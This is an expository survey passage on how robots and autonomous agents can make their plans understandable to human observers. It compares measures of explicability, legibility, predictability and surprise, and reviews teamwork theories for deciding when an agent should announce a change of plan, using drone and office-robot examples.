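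In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot as it switched off five power sources. They steered a small toy robot to jam the sensors at the last three before the larger robot arrived, so they had to guess where the larger robot would go next. They completed the task significantly more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot.

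This measure is the closest formal counterpart of plan continuity, because it measures how well a person can foresee what the agent will do if it keeps to its plan. But it doesn't include the probability that the agent will switch goals. If a fourth fire appears after the drone has visited B, and the drone goes to that fire, the supervisor will have been 98 per cent sure of the wrong destination.

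### Four routes through an office

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) compares explicability, legibility and predictability using an office robot. The robot can move down, left or right on a grid but cannot revisit a square. It is delivering coffee, and the floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. The manager has seen only the first part of its route.

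| Beginning of the route | Which measure favours it |
|---|---|
| Direct, and equally suitable for coffee and mail | Explicability, because it makes sense for either goal |
| Direct, and suitable mainly for coffee | Explicability, and legibility if the manager might also suspect an unknown goal |
| Roundabout, with only one way left to finish | Predictability, although the goal is still unclear |
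| A long detour that makes the mail unreachable | Legibility as roboticists first defined it |

Under the original definitions, a different route can therefore score best on each measure. A plan can also be explicable but not predictable when the goal is known. In the three-fire example, visiting A first is sensible, but an observer can't tell which of the other two fires the agent will visit next.

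Researchers use "predictability" in two senses, which can make results hard to compare. Dragan and colleagues use it to mean how well a whole movement matches what people expect once they know the goal. Fisac and colleagues use it to mean how well people can foresee the rest of a plan after seeing its beginning. The two senses agree only when *t* is zero. In the three-fire example, A, B, C is more predictable in the first sense, and B, C, A in the second. The use of "explicable" also varies. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) uses it for a policy trained with a bonus for actions that help people infer its goal, a property closer to legibility.

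### When none of the observer's explanations fits

The 2021 framework uses Bayes' rule to put the three measures on a common footing. The observer starts with several possible models of the agent, plus an extra one for "something I haven't thought of". This unknown model starts with a low probability and treats every possible behaviour as equally likely, like an agent acting at random. The measures then become three probabilities:

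- Explicability is the probability that the observer gives to all the models except the unknown one.
- Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true goal.
- Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to what the agent will actually do next, up to the end of its plan.

In the parcel example, suppose the manager considers only the two routes and gives the unknown model a probability of 5 per cent. With β at 1, the lobby route has a probability of 1.8 per cent under the manager's ordinary model and 50 per cent under the unknown model. Seeing the robot take that route lowers the manager's confidence in the ordinary model from 95 to 41 per cent. If the manager also knew of another two-minute route, that confidence would fall to 34 per cent, because the robot would have passed up two better options instead of one.

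In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot's detour surprises people more when there are more routes close to the one they expected. Twenty-two people rated the same kind of detour on two maps. Average surprise was 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more of these routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The effect was small, and the analysis excluded people who had not expected the robot to go straight.

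The framework also implies that explicability does not depend on how many models the behaviour fits. In a second study, a route that suited only coffee surprised people about as much as one that suited both coffee and mail. But with 63 people split between two groups, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

In a third study, 27 of 30 people who saw the robot take a long detour thought it was after neither the coffee nor the mail, while 28 of 31 who saw a more sensible route correctly answered coffee. Older definitions of legibility treat the detour as strong evidence for coffee, because the robot can no longer reach the mail. The instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the map also showed a plant and a bin, so people had some encouragement to consider other goals. A supervisor watching a real drone would often have similar reasons for doubt.

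### Planning around the observer's beliefs

An agent can also take the observer's beliefs into account at every step. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a planning problem, made up of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads to each state. In Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware version, the reward also depends on what the observer believes about the agent, so the planner can choose actions for their effect on those beliefs.

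Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended observer-aware planning to observers who see only part of what happens. In one maze, the observer could see only a single row of squares. A robot heading for the goal on the left returned several times to the leftmost visible square to strengthen the observer's belief about its goal, then continued to the goal. When an observer had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing the robot in a visible square, the robot took a longer route that passed through more visible squares.

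Optimising a measure on its own can have odd results. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded a robot only for choosing actions the observer could predict, it could keep choosing "down" for ever without reaching its goal. The observer was wrong about where the robot was but correctly predicted "down" every time. Adding a small penalty for each move solved this. The robot that kept returning to the visible square already had such a penalty, so the designer also has to balance the penalty against the reward.

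Their framework allows a goal to change during execution, which most of the measures above do not. It could therefore represent the drone's switch to Fire B, although the main experiments kept each robot's goal fixed.

### What conforming costs

Plans that meet people's expectations often take longer. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, plans chosen partly for how well people could understand them had 0.4 to 12 per cent more steps than an ordinary planner's. In a second test by Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot delivered drinks and electronic devices. People expected it to carry the drinks and devices separately, so every plan that matched their expectations was less efficient than the most efficient one.

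That expectation was sensible because a drink could spill on a device. People may know about a risk or a social rule that the designer left out of the robot's costs, and conforming to their expectations can then make the robot safer. The robot with the parcel, by contrast, has information that the manager lacks. The more weight its designer puts on explicability, the more likely it is to push through the boxes.

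Conforming to an observer's expectations can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In a simulation in *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024), a robot was heading for goal B while the observer gave goal A a 70 per cent probability. When the planner weighted predictability very heavily, the robot moved more as the observer expected, which made the observer surer of A. With less weight on predictability, the robot gradually guided the observer toward the right goal. With too little, its movements could be hard to predict.

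Sreedharan and colleagues compare explicable behaviour of this kind to a white lie, because it is meant to make the interaction easier but leaves the person with a false belief. They describe a milder version in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the person expects. The agent gives up nothing by doing this, but they still call it a lie by omission. This version would rule out the door plan, which is not optimal for the robot.

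Safety needs a firmer limit than a weight such as α, because a high enough weight will make a planner trade safety for explicability. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, let the designer set a safety bound, then search within it for policies that match people's expectations. One of their methods finds all the policies that no other safe policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another, and a quicker method finds just one of them. A comparable limit of seven minutes on the parcel delivery would rule out the door plan, however much weight the designer put on explicability.

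Even a safe plan can be the wrong one. If the drone continued to Fire A only because its supervisor expected it to, its flight would be explicable, but Fire B would spread. An agent that can communicate may do better to correct the person's beliefs, which researchers call model reconciliation. Once the manager knows about the boxes, the door plan takes nine minutes in the manager's model too, so the manager would expect the lobby plan.

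## Which changes of plan are significant

The robot in the storeroom has good reason to tell the manager about the boxes, but the manager wouldn't want to hear about every chair it steers around. Its designer needs a way to pick out significant deviations, which are departures from the plan that are large or consequential enough that the agent should tell the observer about them. Gervasio and colleagues, whose own agents had puzzled them by going off course, proposed that an agent should volunteer an explanation mainly when it is about to surprise someone.

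### Seven triggers for an explanation

Gervasio and colleagues argue that people judge a computer's mistakes more harshly than another person's, and can lose trust in an agent that only seems to have made one. The agent can explain itself afterwards, but they think it does better to foresee when it will surprise people and explain beforehand. If the drone warns that it is about to divert to a faster-growing fire, the supervisor has no reason to suspect a fault, and has time to overrule it and send a different drone.

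An agent may also explain itself simply to answer a question about where it is going, which Gervasio and colleagues call Inform, or to give a supervisor the background needed to help with a decision the agent is unsure of, which they call Prime. They use Reconcile for explanations that deal with a violated expectation, and all their triggers are for explanations of this kind.

An agent has to know what people expect in order to foresee what will surprise them. Gervasio and colleagues assume that the people and agents on a team want the same things, and then list what anyone would reasonably expect of a teammate, rather than trying to model each person in full. An agent that is about to break one of these expectations should explain why.

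| Trigger | What people expect | How the agent can detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | It will act as it has before in similar situations | Compare the action with past records | A drone aborts a rescue because its engine is on fire |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | Check how rarely the conditions behind the action occur | A drone carrying civilians stops to fight a fire that has trapped another drone |
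| Limits of human knowledge | It knows only what they know | Check whether the decision used information they lack | A navigation app suggests an odd route because of traffic |
| Preference violation | It will respect stated preferences | Check the plan against them | A drone enters a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds |
| Indistinguishable effects | It will choose the obvious option | Look for different actions with similar results | A drone puts out two fires in the less obvious order, which works equally well |
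| Plan deviation | It will follow its plan | Look for significant changes of direction or target | A drone diverts to rescue a newly detected group |
| Indirect trajectory | It will move toward its goal | Compare its real destination with its apparent one | A drone flies to a depot to collect equipment |

One event can set off several triggers. When the drone turns toward Fire B, it deviates from its plan and also acts on information that the supervisor lacks. Gervasio and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

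Their evidence is a 2017 study of four people. Participants looked at snapshots of an invented firefighting and rescue scenario and tried to understand what the drones were doing. In one condition, they saw the drones' current assignments and all known fires and groups, and could ask basic questions. In the other, text pop-ups also explained certain decisions in advance. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one particularly valued those about "anything that was counterintuitive or represented a big change". All four also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities.

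Four people's opinions can support the general idea but can't show which of the seven triggers are worth having. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, came to a similar view after asking people about a kitchen-cleaning robot. Their respondents wanted explanations when the robot surprised them, and the researchers detect surprise by checking whether each action is one a user would expect next.

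### The inertia rule

If the drone and its supervisor have agreed on a plan, the drone can compare its actions with that plan. Researchers score some language-model agents on how well they follow a plan. The supervisor in the firefighting example never saw one. Here, Gervasio and colleagues suggest that the agent assume people expect inertia, meaning that it will keep moving in the same direction and toward the same target. It should then report significant breaks in this pattern. If the break is due to a new target, mentioning the target may be enough. If the agent has reordered targets people already knew about, it should also give the reason.

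An agent can change direction without changing its target, as when a drone flies around a storm. It can also change its target while keeping the same direction, as when a drone carries on past Fire A to a more distant fire. Gergely's infants expected the small circle to take a new path once the barrier was gone, so they relied on its target more than on its direction. Adults who can see the storm would probably do the same, but when they can't see any reason for a turn, they may have only the direction to rely on.

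The rule also depends on the word "significant", which Gervasio and colleagues leave undefined. A correction of one degree presumably doesn't count and a U-turn does, but a designer has to decide about everything in between. In later systems they tried two substitutes, both of which measure the agent's decision rather than anyone's surprise. One system explained its choice of resources when the choice was far enough from the best available. The other, a learning agent in a grid world, looked for points where a small change of action would have led to a very different outcome.

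### How surprising is one step?

The two-target example provides a single case for comparing the candidate measures. The agent steps toward its current goal with probability 0.8 and has a 0.1 chance of switching goals between steps. It takes three steps toward target A and then heads back toward target B.

Surprisal measures how improbable an event was for the observer. It is the negative logarithm of the event's probability. With logarithms to base 2, an event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits. Just before the first step back, the observer, after allowing for a possible switch, gives A a probability of 86 per cent. The step toward B therefore has a probability of 0.86 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.8, or 0.28, and a surprisal of 1.82 bits.

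A different measure is the change in the observer's belief about the goal. Researchers often calculate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

belief shift = Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

The sum covers all possible goals. The first step back lowers the probability of A from 86 to 61 per cent and raises that of B from 14 to 39 per cent. The two terms are therefore −0.30 and 0.58, and the shift is 0.28 bits.

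Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, add a variant of each measure. They work at the self-driving car company Waymo and wanted to detect surprising behaviour in traffic. Residual Information compares what happened with the likeliest thing that could have happened:

Residual Information = log₂(probability of the likeliest event / probability of the actual event)

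Antithesis is the part of the belief shift that comes from outcomes the observer had thought unlikely and now thinks more likely. An outcome counts as unlikely if the logarithm of its probability is below average for the distribution. With two goals, the unlikely outcome is the less probable goal.

| Step | Belief in A, before and after | Surprisal | Belief shift | Residual Information | Antithesis |
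|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to A | 50% → 80% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, to A | 74% → 92% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, to A | 84% → 95% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, to B | 86% → 61% | 1.82 | 0.28 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| 5, to B | 59% → 26% | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 6, to B | 31% → 10% | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The first step back is the least probable action, so its surprisal is highest, but the observer's belief shifts most at the second step, which convinces them that the goal is B. An agent that explained itself at the second step would do so just as the observer was working out the change unaided.

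The table also shows why the Waymo researchers wanted new measures. At the first step, the observer knows nothing yet and the agent hasn't changed its plan, but belief shifts as much as it does at the first step back. Ordinary belief shift counts everything the observer learns, whether or not it was unexpected. Surprisal is above zero even for the most likely step, although an earlier study found that people reported no surprise when the most expected event occurred. Residual Information and Antithesis are zero until the agent turns around.

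Surprisal also has a practical fault. A drone's heading can take any value, so the software has to sort headings into bins before assigning them probabilities. With bins one degree wide instead of ten, each heading becomes about ten times less probable, and its surprisal rises by 3.3 bits even though the drone's behavior hasn't changed. Residual Information avoids this problem because it divides one probability by another.

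All four measures depend on the observer's assumptions. An observer who assumed that the goal never changes would have been surer of A by the fourth step, and that step would have had a surprisal of 2.26 bits. For an observer who thought the agent equally likely to switch or stay, the surprisal would have been only 1 bit.

Psychologists have not settled which signal makes people revise their picture of what someone is doing. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (2026) treats the question as open, with prediction errors as one candidate. *The limited reach of surprise* reports a study in which people marked where one event ended and another began. It found no evidence that they experienced surprising moments as boundaries. An observer may therefore find an action odd without concluding that the agent has started doing something else.

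### Comparing the old plan with the new

The agent can also compare its plans directly. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) measures how much a plan changes when an agent has to replace it, by counting the actions that appear in one plan but not in the other. Repairing the existing plan preserved more of it than planning again from scratch, and could also be faster.

Suppose targets A and B are each six steps from the start, in opposite directions. If the agent switches to B after taking three steps toward A, the old plan has three steps left and the new plan has nine. The plans share no actions, so the distance between them is 12. The distance is 12 as soon as the agent adopts the new plan, before an observer can see any change.

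The distance depends on how the planner describes actions. If it treats each journey as a single action, the distance is only 2. The old plan may also differ from the one the observer expected, so to predict surprise, the agent would have to measure the distance from the expected plan, as Kulkarni and colleagues did when they measured explicability.

Plan stability can also miss a change of order. Patrón and Birch (2009) point out in *Plan proximity* that it treats a plan to do A and then B as identical to a plan to do B and then A. If the drone lists its tasks simply as "put out Fire A" and "put out Fire B", reversing them gives a distance of zero, even though Gervasio and colleagues want an agent to explain this kind of change as well as announce it.

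Patrón and Birch therefore find the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order. They add up the actions left over in each plan and divide by the total number of actions in both. The two firefighting plans share one action by this test and have one left over each, so the difference is 2/4, or 0.5. Their full measure, plan proximity, also includes how similar the plans' intended end states are. Both plans end with both fires out, so giving actions and end states equal weight makes the plans 75 per cent alike, though a crew waiting at Fire A would probably consider them less similar.

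### Counting wasted steps

An outsider cannot compare the agent's plans, but can count the actions that don't help it reach its goal. In *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) consider an agent (the creditor) that has delegated a goal to another agent (the debtor) and wants to know whether the debtor has given up on it.

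Pereira and colleagues' method labels an action as wasted if it increases the estimated distance to the goal and is not one the method predicted from the goal's landmarks. A landmark is a condition that every successful plan has to meet at some point. For example, a box going by air to another city must be on a plane at some stage. The creditor concludes that the debtor has abandoned the goal once wasted actions exceed a fraction θ of all actions so far, which they describe as the creditor's patience. They also treat the goal as abandoned immediately if the debtor destroys something the goal requires and no action can restore it.

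With θ at 0.3, the creditor tolerates the first step back in the two-target example, because only one action out of four is wasted. After the second step back, two out of five are wasted, and the creditor concludes that the agent has abandoned A.

The creditor waits longer as the debtor's good record grows. After 30 steps toward A, the agent would have to take 13 steps back before the creditor reached the same conclusion. An observer who allowed a 10 per cent chance of a switch would favour B after two steps back. The participants in the maze study were more like this observer than the creditor, because they changed their minds quickly after a clear turn.

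The result also depends on when the creditor checks. In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, a plane delivering boxes to two airports first flies to the wrong airport and back, wasting two of its nine actions. With θ at 0.3, the limit is 2.7 wasted actions, so the plane still counts as committed. If the creditor had applied the same rule after the fifth action, the limit would have been 1.5 and the plane would have failed the test, even though it went on to complete the delivery.

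### What depends on the change

None of these measures includes the effect on other people. The Waymo researchers suggest ignoring surprising behaviour that is irrelevant to a driver's own task, such as a pedestrian running across a nearby park, but they leave the exact test for later work. They also suggest that traffic researchers should count a near miss only when two road users come close and at least one is surprised, since a driver who overtakes with little room may have intended to.

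Lim and Dey, whose work Gervasio and colleagues cite, studied software that adapts to its surroundings and found that people needed more explanation when a situation was critical or involved their own goals.

A simple way to include consequences is to multiply the probability that the observer is wrong by the loss the mistake would cause. Suppose someone at target A will waste ten minutes if they keep believing the agent is coming. Just before the first step back, the observer gives A a probability of 86 per cent, so the expected loss is 8.6 minutes. It falls to 6.1 minutes after the first step back, 2.6 after the second and 1.0 after the third. The expected loss from the agent's silence is therefore greatest before the agent has done anything surprising.

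*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) also focuses on the observer's mistake. Its method measures how much the user's expectations differ from the robot's model, then chooses which planned actions to communicate, and in what order, by how much each message would change that difference.

### Five hard cases

The measures agree when the agent makes a sharp turn toward a new goal that somebody cares about. They disagree in less typical cases.

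| Case | Surprisal | Belief shift | Distance between plans | Wasted steps | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route to the same goal | High | Low, unless the route points to another goal | High if the plan lists each leg of the route | Several | Usually small |
| New goal, same next action | Low | Low, and toward the old goal | High | None | Can be large |
| Harmless oddity | High | Low, unless it suggests a fault | Low | One or two | None |
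| Slow drift | Low at every step | Low at every step | High for a new plan, zero for a fault | None at first | Can be large |
| Rare event that explains itself | High | High | High | Several | Often large |

The new route causes trouble because the observer and the agent, like the manager and the robot in the storeroom, may disagree about which steps are wasted. To predict the observer's surprise, the agent has to count the wasted steps using the observer's model.

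The most serious failure occurs when a new goal requires the same next action. Suppose the agent in the two-target example switches after its third step to a target C that lies beyond A. Its next step, still toward A, has a surprisal of only 0.48 bits and raises the observer's belief that A is the goal to 96 per cent, although the goal is now C. An observer cannot detect the switch until the agent passes A. The agent can detect it immediately because it knows both plans, and it can also work out that someone is waiting at A.

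Suppose the drone flies one small, harmless loop and then continues, losing five seconds. The loop is equally unlikely whichever fire the drone is heading for, so it shouldn't change the supervisor's belief about the destination. But it may make the supervisor suspect a fault. Say the supervisor thinks the drone has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, and expects such a loop from 1 per cent of working drones and 20 per cent of faulty ones. After seeing the loop, the supervisor should put the chance of a fault at 51 per cent. A short message might then be worthwhile, to stop the supervisor from recalling a working drone.

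Any measure that scores one step at a time will miss slow drift. Suppose the drone bears slightly left 15 times in a row, and each movement has a probability of 0.45 if the goal is Fire A and 0.55 if it is Fire B. A supervisor who starts out 95 per cent sure of Fire A, and assumes that the goal is fixed, ends up 48 per cent sure. Yet no single movement has a surprisal above 1.14 bits or shifts belief by as much as 0.01 bits. Counting wasted steps doesn't help at first either, because a drone flying 60 degrees off course is still getting closer to Fire A.

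The Waymo researchers' measures can detect drift because they compare the present with an earlier prediction. The researchers call the interval between the two the history window. With a window covering all 15 movements, the supervisor's belief has shifted by 1.27 bits. A longer window also makes a sudden change stand out. In the two-target example, the belief after the second step back differs by 0.92 bits from the prediction made two steps earlier, about three times the shift for that step alone.

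### When the observer can supply the reason

If a drone's engine catches fire once in a thousand flights, the event has a surprisal of about 10 bits. But a supervisor who can see the flames on camera won't ask why the drone is landing.

Foster and Keane offer a theory that fits this case in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*. They propose that people judge how surprising an event is by how much mental effort it takes to explain. In their example, you are walking home and find that your wallet is missing from your pocket. This is surprising, but you can quickly think of explanations, such as having dropped it, left it in a shop or had it stolen. Finding your belt missing from your waist would be more surprising, because it is harder to explain. The only explanation Foster and Keane could eventually think of was that you had left it at airport security.

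In eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people found it. Part of an explanation can be enough to lower surprise. In earlier work, readers were less surprised by a woman's missing wallet if the story had mentioned that her handbag was open. People were judging written stories, so these results don't show how a supervisor would react to a machine.

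Someone who explains surprise by probability can reply that the flames are the improbable event. Once the supervisor has seen them, a landing might have a probability of 95 per cent, and so a surprisal of only 0.07 bits. Foster and Keane accept that probability theories can often be stretched to fit their results, but say that such theories would not have led researchers to the experiments.

The two views differ when two actions are equally unlikely. A turn toward a visible column of smoke and a turn toward empty forest might each have a probability of 2 per cent. Judged by surprisal, both turns need the same amount of explanation, but the supervisor can easily guess the reason for the turn toward smoke. That guess may be wrong. If the drone is turning to avoid high winds, the supervisor may be unsurprised and still expect it in the wrong place.

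People can also be too inexperienced to notice that something is unusual. Foster and Keane repeat an example from the education researcher Jonathan Adler, in which two friends watch American football. One knows little about the game and sees nothing odd in an early punt until the other explains why it is strange. Similarly, a new supervisor might not be surprised to see a drone fly into a no-fly zone. An agent that spoke up only when it expected surprise would then say nothing, so it also has to consider the consequences of its actions.

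### Where to set the threshold

Whichever measure a designer uses, they have to set a threshold for which changes are worth reporting. If it is too low, people get messages they don't need, and if it is too high, they miss some they do need.

Someone monitoring the agent can reduce false alarms by waiting before reporting a switch. In the two-target example, the goal is still A after 61 per cent of first steps back, so a monitor who reported a switch at that point would usually be wrong. The figure falls to 26 per cent after a second step back and 10 per cent after a third, but each extra step leaves less time to respond.

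The agent has an advantage over the monitor because it already knows whether it has changed its goal. The agent's false alarms and misses come from errors in its model of the observer.

Pereira and colleagues measured the trade-off between detecting abandoned goals and avoiding false alarms for outside monitors in eight kinds of simulated planning problem, with 30 cases of each. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, a monitor that tolerated no wasted actions detected every abandoned goal, but only 83 per cent of its alarms were correct. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, all its alarms were correct, but it detected only 60 per cent of the abandoned goals. In three other kinds of problem, including one about delivering packages, the monitor detected every abandoned goal without false alarms at all three tolerances tested.

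These results come from favourable conditions. The creditor knew the debtor's goal and saw every action the debtor took. Planning programs generated the behaviour, and no human observer judged which deviations mattered.

Another way to choose a threshold is to compare the time a message takes to read with the time it could save. If a message takes ten seconds of the supervisor's attention, and leaving out a necessary one wastes five minutes, the agent should send it whenever the chance that it is necessary is above one in 30. This low threshold can produce many messages. Suppose one change of course in 50 matters, and the agent flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. For every 1,000 changes, it would send 116 messages, of which only 18 would be about changes that mattered. The messages would still save more time than they take, but only if the supervisor keeps reading them.

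### Tests in traffic and with robots

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried out their measures on two recordings from Waymo's cars. They used a model trained on real traffic to predict how likely another vehicle was to be in each position at each future moment. In one recording, a car suddenly cut in front of the vehicle on its left, and in the other, a car braked to a stop partway through a right turn.

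Ordinary surprisal stayed above zero even when nothing odd was happening, most obviously in the braking case. Antithesis was zero more often than ordinary belief shift, as the researchers had intended. Antithesis also responds to a change before the vehicle has moved far, because hard braking alters the predicted position sooner than the current one. Longer history windows gave higher peaks that started earlier. It was less clear how far ahead the model should predict, because the best setting differed between the two recordings.

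The researchers picked these two events because they were surprising, so the test cannot measure the false alarm rate. They also did not ask any drivers how surprised they were. The model had learned what traffic usually does, which may differ from what a particular driver expected.

A much earlier traffic service combined surprise with relevance. Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise*, describe software that tagged the state of a traffic bottleneck as surprising if a typical user would think it unlikely enough. It alerted users only if the bottleneck was on their commute and the surprise came during the hours they had chosen for monitoring. The threshold for surprise was a default value, and the researchers considered letting users set their own. They also built models to predict surprises while the roads still looked normal.

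This arrangement could work for the drone. The supervisor might ask to hear about any change that affects the ridge while the ground crew is there, and the drone would then consider only those changes when judging what would surprise the supervisor. But a supervisor's beliefs about an aircraft are harder to model than congestion on a known road.

In *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*, Reitter, Xu and colleagues (2015) tried to model the beliefs of a person supervising a robot. Their model predicts the route that an operator would plan. It uses a rule of thumb, as people planning for robots seem to do, rather than looking for the shortest route. From each point, it takes the available straight line that brings the robot closest to its goal, then repeats this from the end of that line. The researchers had already compared the model with routes chosen by people directing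 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots at a time.

When the robot leaves the predicted route, the system explains why, for example by mentioning broken glass on the floor. Reitter and colleagues don't specify how far the robot must stray before the system gives an explanation, so their rule has the same gap as the inertia rule.

They designed an experiment to compare these selective explanations with continuous explanations, explanations on request and no explanations. Participants would monitor the robot while doing a second task that drew their eyes away from it. The researchers expected only selective explanations to let people do both tasks well. They also planned a follow-up with a robot that makes real mistakes, such as avoiding harmless glass and driving into water, to see whether people would trust it less than a competent one. They intended to analyse results from 40 participants but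 had not finished the experiment when they described it.

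## When and how to announce a change

Once an agent has identified a significant change of plan, it has to decide whether, when and how to mention it. One reason to mention a change is that it would surprise the person. If the two are working together, the agent may also owe the person notice even of a change that would not surprise them.

### What partners owe each other

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but they aren't doing anything together. In the convoy, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home.

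Suppose each driver simply intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that he has no idea where B lives, nothing stops him from speeding away. If B recognises his road, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery while A drives on alone. Even considerate drivers can misread each other. B may see A make a turn, wrongly conclude that A is lost, and make other plans. If B's car breaks down, A may take the stop as a sign that B knows the way, and leave him there.

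Levesque and colleagues solve this by extending the persistent goal, which Cohen and Levesque had defined for a single agent, to a pair. They rely on mutual belief, which means that both partners believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. One partner may discover that the goal is impossible before the other does, and has to stop pursuing it while the other still counts on it. To allow for this, they define a weak goal. Partner *x* has *p* as a weak goal when one of these holds:

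- *x* does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- *x* believes that *p* is true, and wants this to be a mutual belief;
- *x* believes that *p* will never be true, and wants this to be a mutual belief.

Two partners have *p* as a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

- they mutually believe that *p* is false now;
- they mutually believe that both want *p* to become true;
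- they go on mutually believing that each has *p* at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it will never be true, or that their reason for pursuing it, *q*, no longer holds.

The duty to inform follows from the last condition. Suppose the drone and its supervisor share the goal of putting out Fire A, and the drone's pump jams. The drone stops trying to put out the fire, but it is now committed to making the problem mutually known. The same applies if it finds that the fire is already out. Levesque and colleagues compare this to a contract, which requires each party to show the other that the work is done.

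Discovering Fire B matters only if the shared goal depends on a condition, *q*, such as "Fire A is the most urgent fire". In that case, the drone must not give up Fire A until both partners mutually believe that *q* is false, so it has to speak first. But if it plans to visit Fire B and then Fire A, it hasn't given up the goal of putting out Fire A. Under the definition, it then has no duty to say anything, although a crew waiting on the ridge would probably expect to be told. A designer could close this gap by adding a deadline to the goal, such as "Fire A is out by noon".

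Partners may also need to talk when nothing has changed. To count as acting together, they must mutually believe throughout that they are carrying out the action. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why people say "ready" before they start and "uh-huh" along the way.

All this takes effort, and a partner has to keep working even when he suspects the other has given up. Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue in *Teamwork* that agents accept this extra effort because it lets them share a load despite certain failures and misunderstandings. The theory also assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief. To reach it over an unreliable radio, the drone would need a reply to its message, the supervisor would need to know that the reply had arrived, and so on without end.

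### When the person only watches

Now suppose the supervisor has only noticed the drone heading for Fire A. The two have no mutual belief about a shared goal, so they have no joint persistent goal, and the drone may change course without announcing it.

Relying on a drone doesn't create a joint commitment with it. Levesque and colleagues point out that a joint commitment doesn't exist just because one party thinks it does. A ground crew might see a drone coming and drive up to the ridge to meet it, while the drone's software has no record of the crew. If the drone turns away, the crew wastes as much time as if the drone had agreed to meet them.

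The theory therefore explains why partners owe each other notice, but it gives too little guidance to an agent that has no agreement with its audience. Such an agent has to consider how its silence would harm the people relying on it.

### Weighing a message against silence

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* turned the theory into software for teams of simulated helicopter pilots. His earlier pilots had followed coordination rules written for particular situations, and kept failing in new ones. One commander finished a battle and flew home without the rest of the company. In another run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

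The replacement, called STEAM, gives the agents joint intentions, so an agent has to update the team's shared beliefs before it can end a team task. If a pilot sees enemy tanks on the route home, it tells the others to end the current flight plan, rather than taking evasive action on its own. It also gives them the tanks' position so they can avoid the tanks.

As *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out, the theory doesn't specify exactly how agents should reach mutual belief. One earlier system had agents announce that the team had achieved its goal as soon as they believed it. Tambe thought that this kind of openness would produce too many messages, so a STEAM agent speaks only when

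τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_mt is the cost of the poor coordination that would result, and C_c is the cost of sending the message. In good visibility, the pilots don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because everyone can see it and little depends on it. They announce tanks even though the others have probably seen them, because a mistake would do serious harm.

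Sometimes the agent isn't sure that the plan has to change. Tambe then uses a longer rule:

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

The new terms are δ, the probability that the event actually ends the plan, and C_n, the nuisance of calling the plan off unnecessarily. The agent can also send a weaker message that reports only a threat to the plan. This message causes no nuisance but does less good.

Suppose the drone may have to divert to Fire B just as a crew is about to leave for Fire A. There is an 80 per cent chance that the crew doesn't know about Fire B. An unannounced diversion would waste 600 seconds of the crew's time, and calling off the trip unnecessarily would waste 300. Any message takes 10 seconds, and a warning that the drone might divert would save 200 of the 600 seconds. The table shows how many seconds each message saves on average, compared with silence.

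| Chance that the drone will divert | Warn that it might | Announce that it will | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2 | −271 | Say nothing |
| 30% | 38 | −76 | Warn |
| 50% | 70 | 80 | Announce |
| 90% | 134 | 392 | Announce |

With these numbers, a warning is best when the chance of a diversion is between about 6 and 48 per cent. A drone that could only announce a definite change would stay silent until that chance reached 40 per cent.

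The result depends on good estimates, and STEAM's are rough. It uses only low, medium and high values. To estimate τ, it assumes that agents in the same place can see the same things. That is reasonable for helicopters flying together, but a supervisor watching a symbol on a map sees far less than the drone does. If the drone made this assumption about the supervisor, it would speak too rarely.

### Three teams of pilots

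Tambe compared a team that followed the rule with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that communicated only when poor coordination would do serious harm. Each team had four helicopters and flew an attack mission under six sets of conditions, including poor visibility and greater drawbacks to sending messages.

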